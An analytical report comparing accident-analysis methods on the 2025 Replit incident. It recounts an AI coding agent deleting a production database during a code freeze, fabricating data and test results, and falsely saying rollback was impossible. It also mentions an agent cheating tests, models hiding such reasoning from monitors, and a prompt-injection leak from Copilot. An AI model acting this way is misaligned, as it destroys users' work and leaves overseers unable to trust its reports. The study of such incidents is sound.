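# Comparing CAST with Five Whys, Root-Cause Analysis and the Swiss-Cheese Model for AI Agent Incidents

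## Accident analysis and the Replit database deletion

Accident analysis means finding out why an accident happened and what to change to prevent similar ones. Investigators in aviation, medicine, manufacturing and the chemical industry have developed many methods for it, which companies that run AI agents can use when an agent deletes a database or acts outside its task. But the methods are based on different ideas of what causes accidents, so two competent investigators can reach different findings about the same incident and recommend different fixes.

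An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a database connection, over many steps. Its mistakes can therefore delete data, whereas a chatbot's mistakes only produce wrong answers. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, permissions and memory. It is easy to overlook because a newspaper will report "the AI deleted the data" whether the model ignored an instruction, the harness gave it access it should never have had, or both. An incident here is an event that causes a loss or nearly causes one, so a deletion counts even if the data is later recovered.

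### Models, methods and causes

An accident model is a general idea of how accidents happen, such as through a chain of events or a loss of control. An analysis method is a procedure for investigating one incident. Every method relies on an accident model, even if the people using it have never thought about which one, and that model shapes what they look for and therefore what they find. Investigators who picture a chain of events will look for the link to break, while those who picture a loss of control will ask who or what was supposed to be directing the agent, and what they knew at the time.

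Causes, contributing factors and recommendations also need to be distinguished. A cause, in the everyday sense, is something without which the incident would not have happened. A contributing factor made the incident more likely or its effects worse, though the incident might have happened anyway. A recommendation is a change that a particular person or organisation could make. Suppose an agent runs a destructive command on live data, and its user then wastes a day because the agent wrongly tells him that no backup exists. The command is a cause of the loss. The agent's ignorance of the backups is a contributing factor because it prolonged the disruption. Giving the agent no write access to live data is a recommendation, and it would work even if nobody learned why the model chose that command.

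A well-known weakness of the everyday sense of "cause" is that it includes far too much. The loss would not have happened without the command, but the same is true of the user's decision to start the project. Investigators therefore have to select among causes, and they need a stopping rule, explicit or implicit, that determines when they stop asking "why".

In the five whys, an investigator asks "why" of each answer in turn, about five times, to reach a cause worth fixing. Root-cause analysis is a family of methods that trace an incident back to one or a few causes whose removal should prevent recurrence. In the Swiss-cheese model, devised by the psychologist James Reason, harm results when weaknesses in successive defences line up. In CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, investigators treat an accident as a failure to enforce limits on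 a system's behaviour and examine everyone and everything that had a part in enforcing them. Strictly, the Swiss-cheese model is an accident model and the other three are methods, but investigators often use it as a method too.

### The deletion, day by day

This report applies all four methods to an incident from July 2025. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing it in plain English, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build business software companies, was using Replit's agent to make an app around a database of business contacts. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

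Lemkin posted about the project daily on X, and those posts are the main source for the order of events.

- **11 to 13 July.** Lemkin starts posting, with the aim of a working app in 30 days. By day four the agent was overwriting the app unasked, generating false reports, inventing people and putting fake entries into the real database, as reported by Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Day four was 13 July by the count in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.
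- **17 July, day eight.** Lemkin complains that the agent has been "lying and being deceptive all day", producing fake data and fake reports and misreporting a unit test (a small automated check on one piece of code). He and the agent rewrite the app's core pages. At the end of that day, by his account, the agent deletes the production database, the live one that holds the real records.
- **18 July, day nine.** Lemkin tells the story on X and posts screenshots of the agent's messages. The agent tells him that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, is impossible. He tries one and it works.
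- **19 and 20 July.** Lemkin goes back to work on the app. On the 20th he writes that nobody can enforce a code freeze in such tools, and that the agent broke the latest one seconds after he had posted this. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responds publicly the same day.
- **22 July.** Lemkin says that he will go on using Replit.

Published dates for the deletion differ by a day. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 18 July. But Lemkin's post of the 18th, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), places the deletion at the end of "yesterday", or 17 July, and that seems the better evidence. The rollback post is dated 18 July in LatestLY and 19 July in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), which time zones might explain. Some headlines also described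 the agent as wiping a "codebase", but Lemkin's complaint and Masad's reply both concern the database.

### What the agent had been told

The agent had a written directive, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", in a file named replit.md. It cited this directive in a message that appears in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Analytics India Magazine reported that another rule required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is to change the code.

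Lemkin has also said that he told the agent something eleven times in capital letters, but it is less clear what he told it. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from his company, SaaStr, ties the eleven warnings to the freeze, whereas The Register quotes the remark beside his complaint about invented people. It is also unclear when the freeze began. Lemkin says that he and the agent rewrote core pages on the 17th, so the freeze either began late that day or allowed exceptions.

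All of these orders were text for the model to read, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze. It also says the preview, development and live versions of the app shared one database, which nobody at SaaStr had suspected. When people asked Lemkin why he had let the agent access production data, he answered that he had never given it permission or known that it had any, according to JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025).

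### Whose word each fact rests on

Much of the usual account of the incident comes from the agent itself. Lemkin asked it what had happened and posted the explanations it generated, which are not a log of its actions. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, makes the general point that a language model predicts what "sounds right", and an account of panicking sounds right after a disaster. The agent's explanations also differ from Replit's. In one quoted by JikGuard, the agent calls its false test results "deliberate fabrication" and denies that they were a hallucination, the usual term for a model confidently making something up. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Replit attributed the false statement about rollback to hallucination. Both descriptions could be right, since they concern different falsehoods,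 but the agent's own account is not enough to confirm either.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Lemkin and Masad |
| A code freeze was in force | Lemkin; the agent's messages agree; Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint without giving details |
| Development work could reach production data | SaaStr and Masad |
| The loss came to 1,206 executives and 1,196 or more companies | The agent's count, which SaaStr later repeated |
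| The agent ran the command `npm run db:push` | The agent only |
| It did so because it saw an empty database and "panicked" | The agent only |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent only, and it was false |
| The data came back | Lemkin and Replit |

Masad confirmed that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible. He added that Replit had backups with a one-click restore, and that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. He did not confirm which command the agent ran, how many records it deleted or why.

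The missing confirmation of the command matters because the agent's own messages, as 80 Level gives them, are harder to follow than the usual account, in which the agent panicked and ran a command that wiped the data. In one message, the agent reports that the system worked when Lemkin last logged in but that the database now "appears empty", as if something had cleared it in between. In another, it says that it ran the command *because* the database appeared empty, and that it thought this was safe because Drizzle, the tool that manages the app's database tables, had reported "No changes detected". It also recalls Lemkin telling it to stop, which would mean he was at the keyboard at the time.

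Taken literally, this means the data was gone before the command ran. An earlier command may have emptied the tables. Or the tables may have been intact and the first queries failed for some other reason, in which case the panic story could be true. The agent's account may also be wrong about the order. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data, but not which action deleted it.

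This material includes the agent's most quoted line, that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". It also includes the score of 95 out of 100 that the agent gave the severity of its own conduct when Lemkin asked for one, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin himself put little trust in these statements. He had the agent write an apology letter and found it "full of half truths", according to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

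The rollback is better documented. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database. But Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that covers database changes as well as code. Neon, the database company whose technology supported Replit's history feature, likewise describes each saved point as a snapshot of both. The feature therefore existed and was documented, contrary to what the agent wrote. Reports disagree only about who used it. Fortune says that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while an interview with Masad, the opening of which appears in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Lemkin later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent told him instead of relying on it.

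### The fictional users were not a cover-up of the deletion

In Lemkin's posts, the agent fabricated data before it deleted the database. On 17 July he complained of fake data and fake reports, describing the agent's conduct throughout that day, before the deletion at the end of it. In that post he accused the agent of covering up "bugs and issues". According to Gil, the agent was inventing people by day four, several days earlier. Many reports reverse this order, saying that the agent deleted the database and then invented thousands of users to hide the deletion. SFist, for example, presents the fabricated user data as an attempt to cover up the incident.

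The figure of 4,000 comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, in which he described a 4,000-record database full of people who did not exist. The Register gives no date for the video, and the "weekend of vibe hacking" he mentions in it could be 12 and 13 July or the weekend after the deletion. But The Register lists the fictional people among the agent's "other errors", and Lemkin does not say in his posts that the agent made them to disguise an empty database.

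Lemkin separately accused the agent of concealment. On 18 July he wrote that it "hid and lied about" the deletion, that it had again claimed its unit tests had passed, and that he found out only when a batch job failed and he pressed it for a reason. The accusation might be fair, since the message suggesting that "something happened" to the data reads like an evasion. But we would also expect that message from an agent whose harness had not carried over a record of its earlier commands, and investigators would need the logs to determine which explanation is correct.

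### What nobody published

Those logs are not public. Lemkin posted screenshots but, as The Stack pointed out, not his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit has not released the commands the agent ran, the instructions its harness supplied or the database's record of what removed the rows. In a post that NDTV and others carried, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit later published a blog post of roughly 600 words, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which is mainly about new features. Neither Replit nor anyone independent seems to have published a formal investigation report.

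This means that any method can only guess at why the model chose a particular command, however many times an investigator asks "why". Claims about the model's surroundings are better supported: development work could reach live data, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent lacked documentation on rollback. Replit and its unhappy customer agreed on the first and last of these points, though they had little reason to agree with each other, and Masad at least accepted the complaint about the freeze.

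In the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, an automatic classifier entered "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause of the risk. That isn't false, but it gives Replit and Lemkin very little to act on. An investigator using any of the four approaches needs a better answer to why the deletion happened and what should change.

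## Five whys and root-cause analysis, and why they stop at "the model erred"

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who developed Toyota's production system, taught his staff to ask "why" five times whenever they found a problem. In his best-known example, a machine stopped because an overload blew a fuse. The overload happened because a bearing had too little lubrication. The lubrication was poor because the pump was weak, the pump was weak because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because no strainer kept metal scrap out. Someone who stopped at the first answer would have replaced the fuse, and it would have blown again.

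A team begins by writing down the problem, then asks "why" repeatedly, with five as only a rule of thumb. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *5 Whys* tells teams to keep asking "until you reach the root cause", which doesn't by itself help them recognise one. Ohno's example has the same gap, as the title of Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026) suggests. It leaves open why the pump had no strainer. The designer may have left it out, or a mechanic may have taken it off and forgotten to put it back, and each explanation calls for a different fix.

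Hospitals widely adopted five whys. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, lists the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service among its promoters, and argues that it is popular because of its simplicity and its association with Toyota, not because of evidence that it works. NHS England and NHS Improvement have since become more cautious about it. Their guide, *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), describes the result as a "very superficial review of a simple problem" and warns against relying on the method for incidents that arise from a complex system.

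Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, was stricter than the training guides. He held that the only correct way to answer a "why" is to go and look. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) reproduces a Toyota web page, since removed, in which he complained that trainees instead listed five causes by deduction. A factory worker can take the pump apart and inspect the shaft. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is reading the log of its inputs and commands, which Replit has not published.

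### Root-cause analysis

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes root-cause analysis as a range of approaches and tools, of which the five whys is one. Investigators usually begin with a timeline, which for the Replit deletion would run from the agent's first unrequested changes to the rollback. Many then draw a fishbone diagram, with the problem at the head and a bone for each category of possible cause, such as equipment, procedures or training. An empty bone is easy to see, so a team that has written ten things about the model will notice if it has written nothing about permissions.

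The investigators then classify the factors. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, describes a scheme that Australia's transport safety bureau used for the Lockhart River crash, in which the crew flew an aircraft into the ground while it was under control. The bureau's diagram has 25 factors on five levels. Only four are individual actions, and nine are "risk controls". These are organisational measures, present or missing, that could have reduced the risk. The rest are local conditions, organisational influences and the crash itself. Under this scheme, the Replit agent's command would be an individual action, and the lack of separation between development and live data would be a missing risk control.

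The last step is to select one or a few root causes. In definitions drafted for an attempted international standard, Ladkin defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor (roughly, a cause in the everyday sense) that has no causal predecessor under the stopping rule in use. He adds that the rule should be "reasoned and explicit". On this definition, what counts as a root cause depends on the stopping rule, so investigators who adopted a different rule would get a different root cause.

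### Two chains for one deletion

A five whys analysis of the Replit deletion could start with the problem that Jason Lemkin's business contacts disappeared from his live app.

1. Why did the records disappear? The agent deleted data from the production database. *Supported: Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, both say so.*
2. How did that come about? The agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that alters the database's tables. *Unsupported: only the agent's own messages name the command.*
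3. Why did it run the command? The database looked empty and the agent "panicked". *Unsupported: again this comes only from the agent, and it fits badly with answer 2, since a database that was already empty had nothing left to lose.*
4. Why did it not ask Lemkin first? The model ignored its instructions. *Partly supported: Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the agent later cited a written directive against unapproved changes. But nobody has shown that the harness put that directive in front of the model at the time, so "ignored" is an inference.*

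The second chain has the same problem and the same first answer.

1. Why did the records disappear? The agent deleted data from the production database. *Supported, as before.*
2. Why did the code freeze not prevent this? The freeze was text for the model to read, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. *Supported by Lemkin and his company, SaaStr. Masad accepted the complaint about the freeze without giving details.*
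3. Why did a mistake in development work cost Lemkin his live records? The agent could write to the production database. *Supported by SaaStr and by Masad.*

Both chains are valid by the method's standard, because each answer, if true, helps to explain the one above it. They diverge at the second question, where one investigator asked what the agent did next and the other asked why the freeze had failed. Both questions are reasonable, and the five whys gives no basis for choosing between them, so the outcome depends on the investigator, who probably doesn't notice that there was a choice.

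The evidence does favour the second chain. Minoura's rule about going to look would exclude the second and third answers of the first chain, since no one has observed anything that supports them. But if Replit released logs showing the command, the directive in the model's input and the deletion that followed, an investigator could establish most of the first chain. The second would remain just as true, and the team would still have to decide which one to act on.

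### The argument that these methods stop too early

Critics of the five whys and of root-cause analysis come at them from several directions. Applied to AI agents, their case amounts to this:

1. A chain of whys follows one branch of an incident's causes.
2. Every cause has causes of its own, so the chain needs a stopping rule.
3. The usual rule is to stop at a familiar cause near the event that somebody knows how to fix.
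4. When an AI agent is involved, that cause is the model.
5. So investigators who use these methods will tend to stop at "the model erred".

The first premise is true of the five whys as trainers usually teach it. Card describes an incident in which hospital staff gave a patient medication meant for someone else. One chain goes from an unchecked wristband to a missing wristband, a broken printer, jammed labels and poor printer design. In another, the hospital bought an unreliable printer because it did not regard printers as safety-critical. A third goes from two patients with similar names sharing a room, to a norovirus outbreak, to a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. Even an unusually thorough team that followed two chains would cover only two of the 30 pathways. The exact numbers matter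 little, because they depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes, but two chains would still miss most of the pathways in a much coarser diagram.

A favourite training example has the same narrowness. In the usual telling, harsh cleaning chemicals were wearing away the Washington Monument. The cleaners used them to remove pigeon droppings, the pigeons came to eat spiders, the spiders came for midges, and the midges came because the lights went on early in the evening. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. Card reports that the building was the Lincoln Memorial, that the damage came from water, and that pigeons were not an issue. The midges were real, and the delay reduced their numbers by about 85 per cent. But tourists who had travelled a long way for photographs complained every day, and the delay was abandoned. The reasoning about insects was sound, but the chain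 left out the effect on visitors.

The first premise fits root-cause analysis as a whole much less well. The Lockhart River diagram, for example, follows more than one branch. Peerally and colleagues nevertheless think that hospital investigations too often end in a simple linear story, and that timelines and the five whys make this worse. They mostly criticize how hospitals carry out root-cause analysis, and they still call the method promising. So the premise holds for the five whys and for a common way of using the other tools.

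The second premise is difficult to deny. Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the choice of a first event is arbitrary, because an investigator could always add an earlier one. The engineer John Allspaw quotes this passage in O'Reilly's *The infinite hows* and adds that people have found a root cause when they stop looking. But the premise is true of every method, and a CAST investigator has to stop somewhere too. An objection to the five whys therefore has to be that its stopping rule is bad or usually unstated, rather than that it needs one.

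### Which causes investigators find convenient

The third premise is therefore the crucial one. In the same passage, Leveson gives several reasons why investigators stop where they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, a departure from some standard, or the first thing that somebody feels able to correct. They may run out of information, especially when the causes lead to a person, because it is difficult to trace causes back "through" a human being. Or they may have reached an explanation that doesn't embarrass anyone important.

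In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson uses the researcher John Carroll's phrase "root cause seduction" to describe how people settle on a convenient root cause because having one gives them an illusion of control. Her example is Boeing's 737 MAX. The company's chief executive described the two crashes as chains of events that a software fix could break. Leveson asks instead about competition with Airbus, the lack of a backup for a critical sensor, and the regulator's resources. She admits she was speculating, because the accident reports had not yet come out.

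If investigators stop at convenient causes, similar accidents should recur. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compares this to a game of "whack a mole". Peerally and colleagues describe a case in which a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought in by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time picked by the surgeon.

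One case cannot show how often this happens, and the second error might have occurred even after a better investigation. Peerally and colleagues also draw on wider research into hospital investigations. They report that teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out anything the organisation feels unable to change, and that they persistently tend to choose weak remedies such as reminders. This supports the third premise better than Leveson's examples do, because she is criticising competitors of a method she invented. However, all of this evidence comes from people in industries with decades of habits, and it may not carry over to AI agents.

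Card makes almost the opposite complaint. He says users of the five whys learn to target the most distant cause they reach, conventionally the fifth, as if that were always the best place to intervene, and he sees no reason to believe it is. If a hospital could make it impossible to give medication without checking a wristband, it wouldn't need to address any more distant cause to prevent that error. Fixing a badly designed printer, which is further back in the chain, would be a much worse way to prevent it.

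Both complaints could be accurate, since one concerns what trainers teach and the other what organisations do under pressure. But together they suggest that "too early" is the wrong description of the fault, because the direction of the chain matters more than its length. The chain that ends at database access has three answers, one fewer than the chain that ends at the model. Yet it reaches something that Replit could change with confidence, and every answer in it has support from somebody other than the agent. An investigator who extended the four-answer chain by asking why the model had ignored its instructions would soon be guessing about how Anthropic trained Claude.

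### Is the model the convenient cause?

There is some reason to think investigators will treat models as they have long treated pilots. Leveson observes that operators are almost always in the chain of events, so an investigator can select something they did and call it the root cause. An AI agent is, by definition, in the chain of every AI agent incident. Investigators also tend to lose the causal trail at the model, as they do at a person, because nobody can tell from the outside why a model generated one command instead of another.

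Writing for O'Reilly, Allspaw gives another reason, arguing that asking "why?" easily turns into asking "who?". In his example, a server fails because an engineer used an obscure subsystem in the wrong way. The engineer did so because he did not know how to use it properly, and the next answers concern his training and a manager who doesn't think much of training. The chain explains the failure by listing people's shortcomings. Allspaw calls one of these answers effectively a tautology, because "used it wrongly" and "didn't know how to use it properly" mean nearly the same thing.

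The same criticism applies to "the model ignored its instructions." The freeze forbade changes, so any deletion by the agent counts as a failure to follow instructions. If we already know that the agent deleted data during the freeze, we learn very little from being told that it disobeyed. We would want to know what text the model had received, how it had interpreted an apparently empty database, and whether it would do the same thing again.

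Even so, the fourth premise is the weakest. Masad's public reply to Lemkin was about access to production data, backups and missing documentation, not the model. Replit had a commercial reason for this, since it built the platform but not Claude. The third premise also counts against the fourth. If investigators stop at the first thing they know how to fix, a company that cannot retrain the model would be expected to stop at the harness, which it can change in an afternoon.

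Where an analysis stops probably depends on who is investigating. Peerally and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands", in which suppliers contribute to an accident but the hospital investigating it has no control over them. A Replit customer controls neither the model nor the platform, so "the AI did it" may be the only conclusion they can reach. A journalist has even less access. The automatic classifier that listed "AI" as the entity behind the Replit incident used only public reports. A platform company may also prefer to blame the model rather than its own product design, though Replit seems not to have done so.

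The conclusion should therefore be weaker than the fifth premise. A five-whys investigator can stop at "the model erred" without breaking the method's rules, and outsiders with little information are likely to. There is no good evidence yet on how often companies with full access stop there.

### What defenders of the five whys reply

Defenders say these criticisms describe the method done badly. Graban (2015), in *Rethinking the Five Whys*, agrees that problems rarely have a single neat root cause, but thinks the method's value lies in the habit of asking why, however many times. The Lean Thinker's *Not Just Asking Why?* (2008) argues that each "why" should start a new investigation. In a lesson based on Ohno's machine example, John Shook, a senior adviser at the Lean Enterprise Institute, says people should gather facts and understand the work before they ask why.

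A chain of whys can also branch. Minoura used to ask his trainees five more whys about each cause they had given him. ThinkReliability sells training in its own version of the technique, and its *Case-Study* expands Toyota's example of a stopped welding robot from five whys to seven and then to 17, with branches for the lost production and the cost of replacing the bearings.

A branched five whys works fairly well on the Replit deletion. One branch starts with why the agent could write to the production database. According to SaaStr, the preview, development and live versions of the app shared a single database. Replit has not explained why, though it may have been because a beginner would find one database simpler. Another branch starts with why Lemkin believed for a time that his data had gone for good. The agent had told him that rollback was impossible, and Masad says that it lacked access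 to the right internal documentation. Replit has not publicly explained that either. The analysis therefore gets past the model to Replit's decisions about its product, and stops there only for lack of public information.

This reply answers the first premise and makes the fifth seem to describe poor practice. But it creates a new problem. Minoura found that when he asked for five more whys on each cause, he got so many back that "you end up totally confused as to which of them is important". He thought the solution was proper training in observation, but Card's diagram has 75 or more entries, which suggests that observation will not always be enough.

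The Lean Enterprise Institute has a better suggestion for choosing between branches. It says a successful five whys leads to the parameter that controls the result, so that someone can return it to its standard value. This test would favour the second Replit chain, because an engineer can turn off write access, and an agent without it cannot delete live records whatever the model does. Nobody at Replit can make the model obey every time. However, the test was made for factory processes that run thousands of times, and after a single incident a team cannot measure whether changing the parameter has worked.

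A company might also keep the five whys for simple problems, as the English health service now advises. Paradies asks how anyone would know that a problem is simple before solving it. He sells a competing method, but it's a fair question about AI agents. On 18 July the Replit incident looked like one bad command. It looked more complicated only after the discovery that three versions of an app shared a database.

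### "I panicked" as evidence

Two of the four answers in the first chain come only from the agent. Investigators have always had to rely on witnesses, and Peerally and colleagues note that what hospital staff tell investigators depends on what they are willing and able to share. An agent's account might therefore seem to deserve the same cautious acceptance as a nurse's.

The comparison fails because the two accounts come from different sources. A nurse who explains a mistake remembers at least some of what she saw and intended. When Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the database, the model had no stored record of the computation that had produced the command. It generated new text from whatever the harness gave it at that moment, which would normally include earlier messages, perhaps some tool results, and Lemkin's angry question. Torsten Volk's point about text that "sounds right"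 therefore applies, because the model could generate "I panicked" whether or not anything resembling panic had affected the earlier output.

Some of the agent's statements are better evidence than others, though. If the harness kept the earlier commands in the model's input, the agent's report that it ran `npm run db:push` could be nearly a copy of that record. Its statement about motive has no such source. An investigator could therefore use the report of the command as a lead to check against the database's own records, and give the stated motive almost no weight. Even the agent's factual statements need checking, since the one about rollback was false.

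Many agents generate a third kind of text before they act, a written "chain of thought" or reasoning trace in which they work through the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes such traces as especially useful to investigators and cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on OpenAI's models. In one evaluation, an agent wrote a plan in its trace to cheat by skipping the tests of its code, then carried it out. We would learn much more from a trace timestamped 17 July than from an apology written on the 18th.

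Reasoning traces also have limits. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research in which models' written reasoning did not always reflect what had produced their answers. Baker and colleagues found that developers can make this worse by penalising models for reasoning about cheating, because the models can learn to leave that reasoning out and still cheat. So a trace in which the model mentions the freeze and then sets it aside would be good evidence that it had received the instruction, but a trace with no mention of the freeze would be hard to interpret.

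This also limits Allspaw's alternative to the five whys. He recommends asking people "how?" questions, such as what they were seeing and what they expected to happen, to learn why an action made sense at the time. These questions would work well with Lemkin and Replit's engineers, but the agent would only generate more text if asked them after the event. Investigators with a complete log can, however, read every word the model received. Accident investigators seldom have an equivalent record, since nobody can replay exactly what a tired pilot noticed.

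### Three types of cause and the records that test them

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for AI agent incidents, adapted from methods used in aviation and other industries, that sorts causes into three types. System factors are choices in an agent's training and design that stay the same from one use to the next, including the developer's standing instructions and the harness code. Contextual factors are specific to the task: what the user asked for, which tools the agent had, and what information it could get. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive errors" describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

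Each type is listed with the records an investigator would need to test it. The example below applies the framework to Replit, with candidate causes taken from the public accounts and the gaps in them.

| Type of cause | Candidates in the Replit deletion | Records that would test them |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The harness had no means of enforcing a freeze, or failed to pass the written directive to the model | Standing instructions, harness logs, system documentation and change logs |
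| Contextual factor | The agent had more database access than its task needed, and no documentation on rollback | Lemkin's prompts, tool permissions, tool guides, and the state of the database before and after |
| Cognitive error | The model took a failed query for an empty database, or took "No changes detected" to mean that the command was safe | Reasoning traces, the model's responses and commands, timestamps |

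The framework improves on a bare chain of whys because anyone who fills in all three rows has to consider permissions and documentation, even if the model's conduct seems to explain the whole incident. Ezell and colleagues also treat cognitive errors as the causes closest to the incident, which arise *because of* system and contextual factors. An investigator who follows them therefore cannot stop at "the model erred" and has to ask which of those factors led to the error.

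It cannot produce evidence that nobody has released. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. We lack the same kind of evidence about how the Replit agent interpreted its directive.

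Developers may also delete records or never store them. Ezell and colleagues note that, when they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and stored nothing under agreements with some approved customers. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. That seems sensible, but it requires more storage and puts privacy at risk, since a coding agent's logs may well contain its users' business data.

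A more serious weakness is that the framework from Ezell and colleagues has no category for management. The aviation scheme they cite as a model has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences. Their framework has a category for a harness that could not enforce a freeze, but none for the people who decided to release it in that state, or for what they knew about the risk. An investigator could add these, but the framework includes no reminder to do so.

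### When the model is the right finding

Investigators can still blame the model, because it is sometimes at fault. Always looking elsewhere would be the opposite mistake.

Ezell and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025 in which users could reasonably have said that the model had gone wrong. In April, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which became excessively flattering. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced Grok's behaviour to a change in its standing instructions, which somebody could reverse without changing the model. OpenAI attributed the flattery to changes in training that had each looked beneficial and that "may have played a part" in combination. In OpenAI's case the fault was in the model, and the useful finding was about how the company had trained it.

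Replit could tell these situations apart by restoring a copy of the database, giving the same version of Claude the same inputs a few hundred times, and counting how often the agent ran a destructive command. If it did so frequently with the directive plainly in its input, the model would have a tendency to disobey, and Anthropic would need to know. If it did so only when the harness had dropped the directive, the fault would be in the harness. One destructive run in several hundred would be harder to classify. That rate might be about as low as current models can achieve, in which case "the model erred" would be true, and Replit should expect the error to happen again.

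Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers prepare for such reruns by recording the exact model version and its settings, and by giving investigators secure access. Replit and Anthropic may have run something similar in private. If they did and found the model at fault, that would confirm the first chain without weakening the second, because the agent's write access would still explain how one bad command could reach Lemkin's live records.

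## The Swiss-cheese model and defences that fail together

The model's disobedience and the agent's write access to live data could both be causes of the Replit deletion, but neither produced the other, so a single chain of whys can't easily include both. James Reason built his accident model for this situation. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) described disasters as the meeting of many causal factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". In his view, front-line operators rarely start the trouble, but usually provide the last local trigger for weaknesses that managers and designers created long before.

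### Slices, holes and a pub napkin

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the history of the Swiss-cheese diagram. James Reason studied everyday slips, such as the time he put cat food in a teapot, before he turned to accidents. In 1987 John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of placing several safeguards between a fault and a disaster. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the Swiss-cheese image a few years later.

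A defence is anything that people rely on to keep a hazard from doing harm, such as an alarm, a rule or a second pair of eyes. No defence is perfect, so the model draws each one as a slice of cheese with holes. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure, by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. They usually weaken a defence only briefly. Latent conditions are weaknesses in an organisation or design, and they can lie dormant for years. The holes therefore open and close, and harm usually occurs only when holes in many defences briefly line up.

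Reason first wrote of latent "errors" and "failures", but changed the word to "conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. The distinction applies to Replit's shared database, which may have been a reasonable choice until an app held real records.

The Swiss-cheese diagram is the simplest of several versions of Reason's model. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, reproduces a fuller version from Reason's 1997 book. In it, a triangle beneath the slices connects unsafe acts to workplace conditions, and workplace conditions to organisational decisions. A separate path runs directly from the organisation to the defences, so an accident can happen without any front-line error. Hopkins gives the two space shuttle disasters as examples, since no unsafe act by either crew contributed to them.

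The Swiss-cheese model is an accident model with no procedure for deciding which slices to draw or how to find the holes. Others built methods on it to fill that gap. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and organisational influences. Australia's transport safety bureau, which took over from Lee's bureau, adapted Reason's model for diagrams like its five-level one of the Lockhart River crash. Anyone using the model without such a method has to list the defences first.

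### The Replit deletion, layer by layer

Six defences existed, or could have existed, to stop the Replit agent from causing the permanent loss of Lemkin's business contacts. The entries below rely on public statements by Lemkin, SaaStr and Masad, and treat the agent's own messages as weaker evidence.

| Defence | Did it exist? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze instruction | Yes, as text | Failed, though nobody has shown exactly what text the language model had received |
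| Human approval | Only as a written rule to show changes and wait for permission | Failed; no public account mentions a mechanism that would have held a command back until Lemkin agreed |
| Limits on the agent's tools | Not for this database | The agent could write to live records |
| Separation of development from production | No | The preview, development and live versions of the app shared one database |
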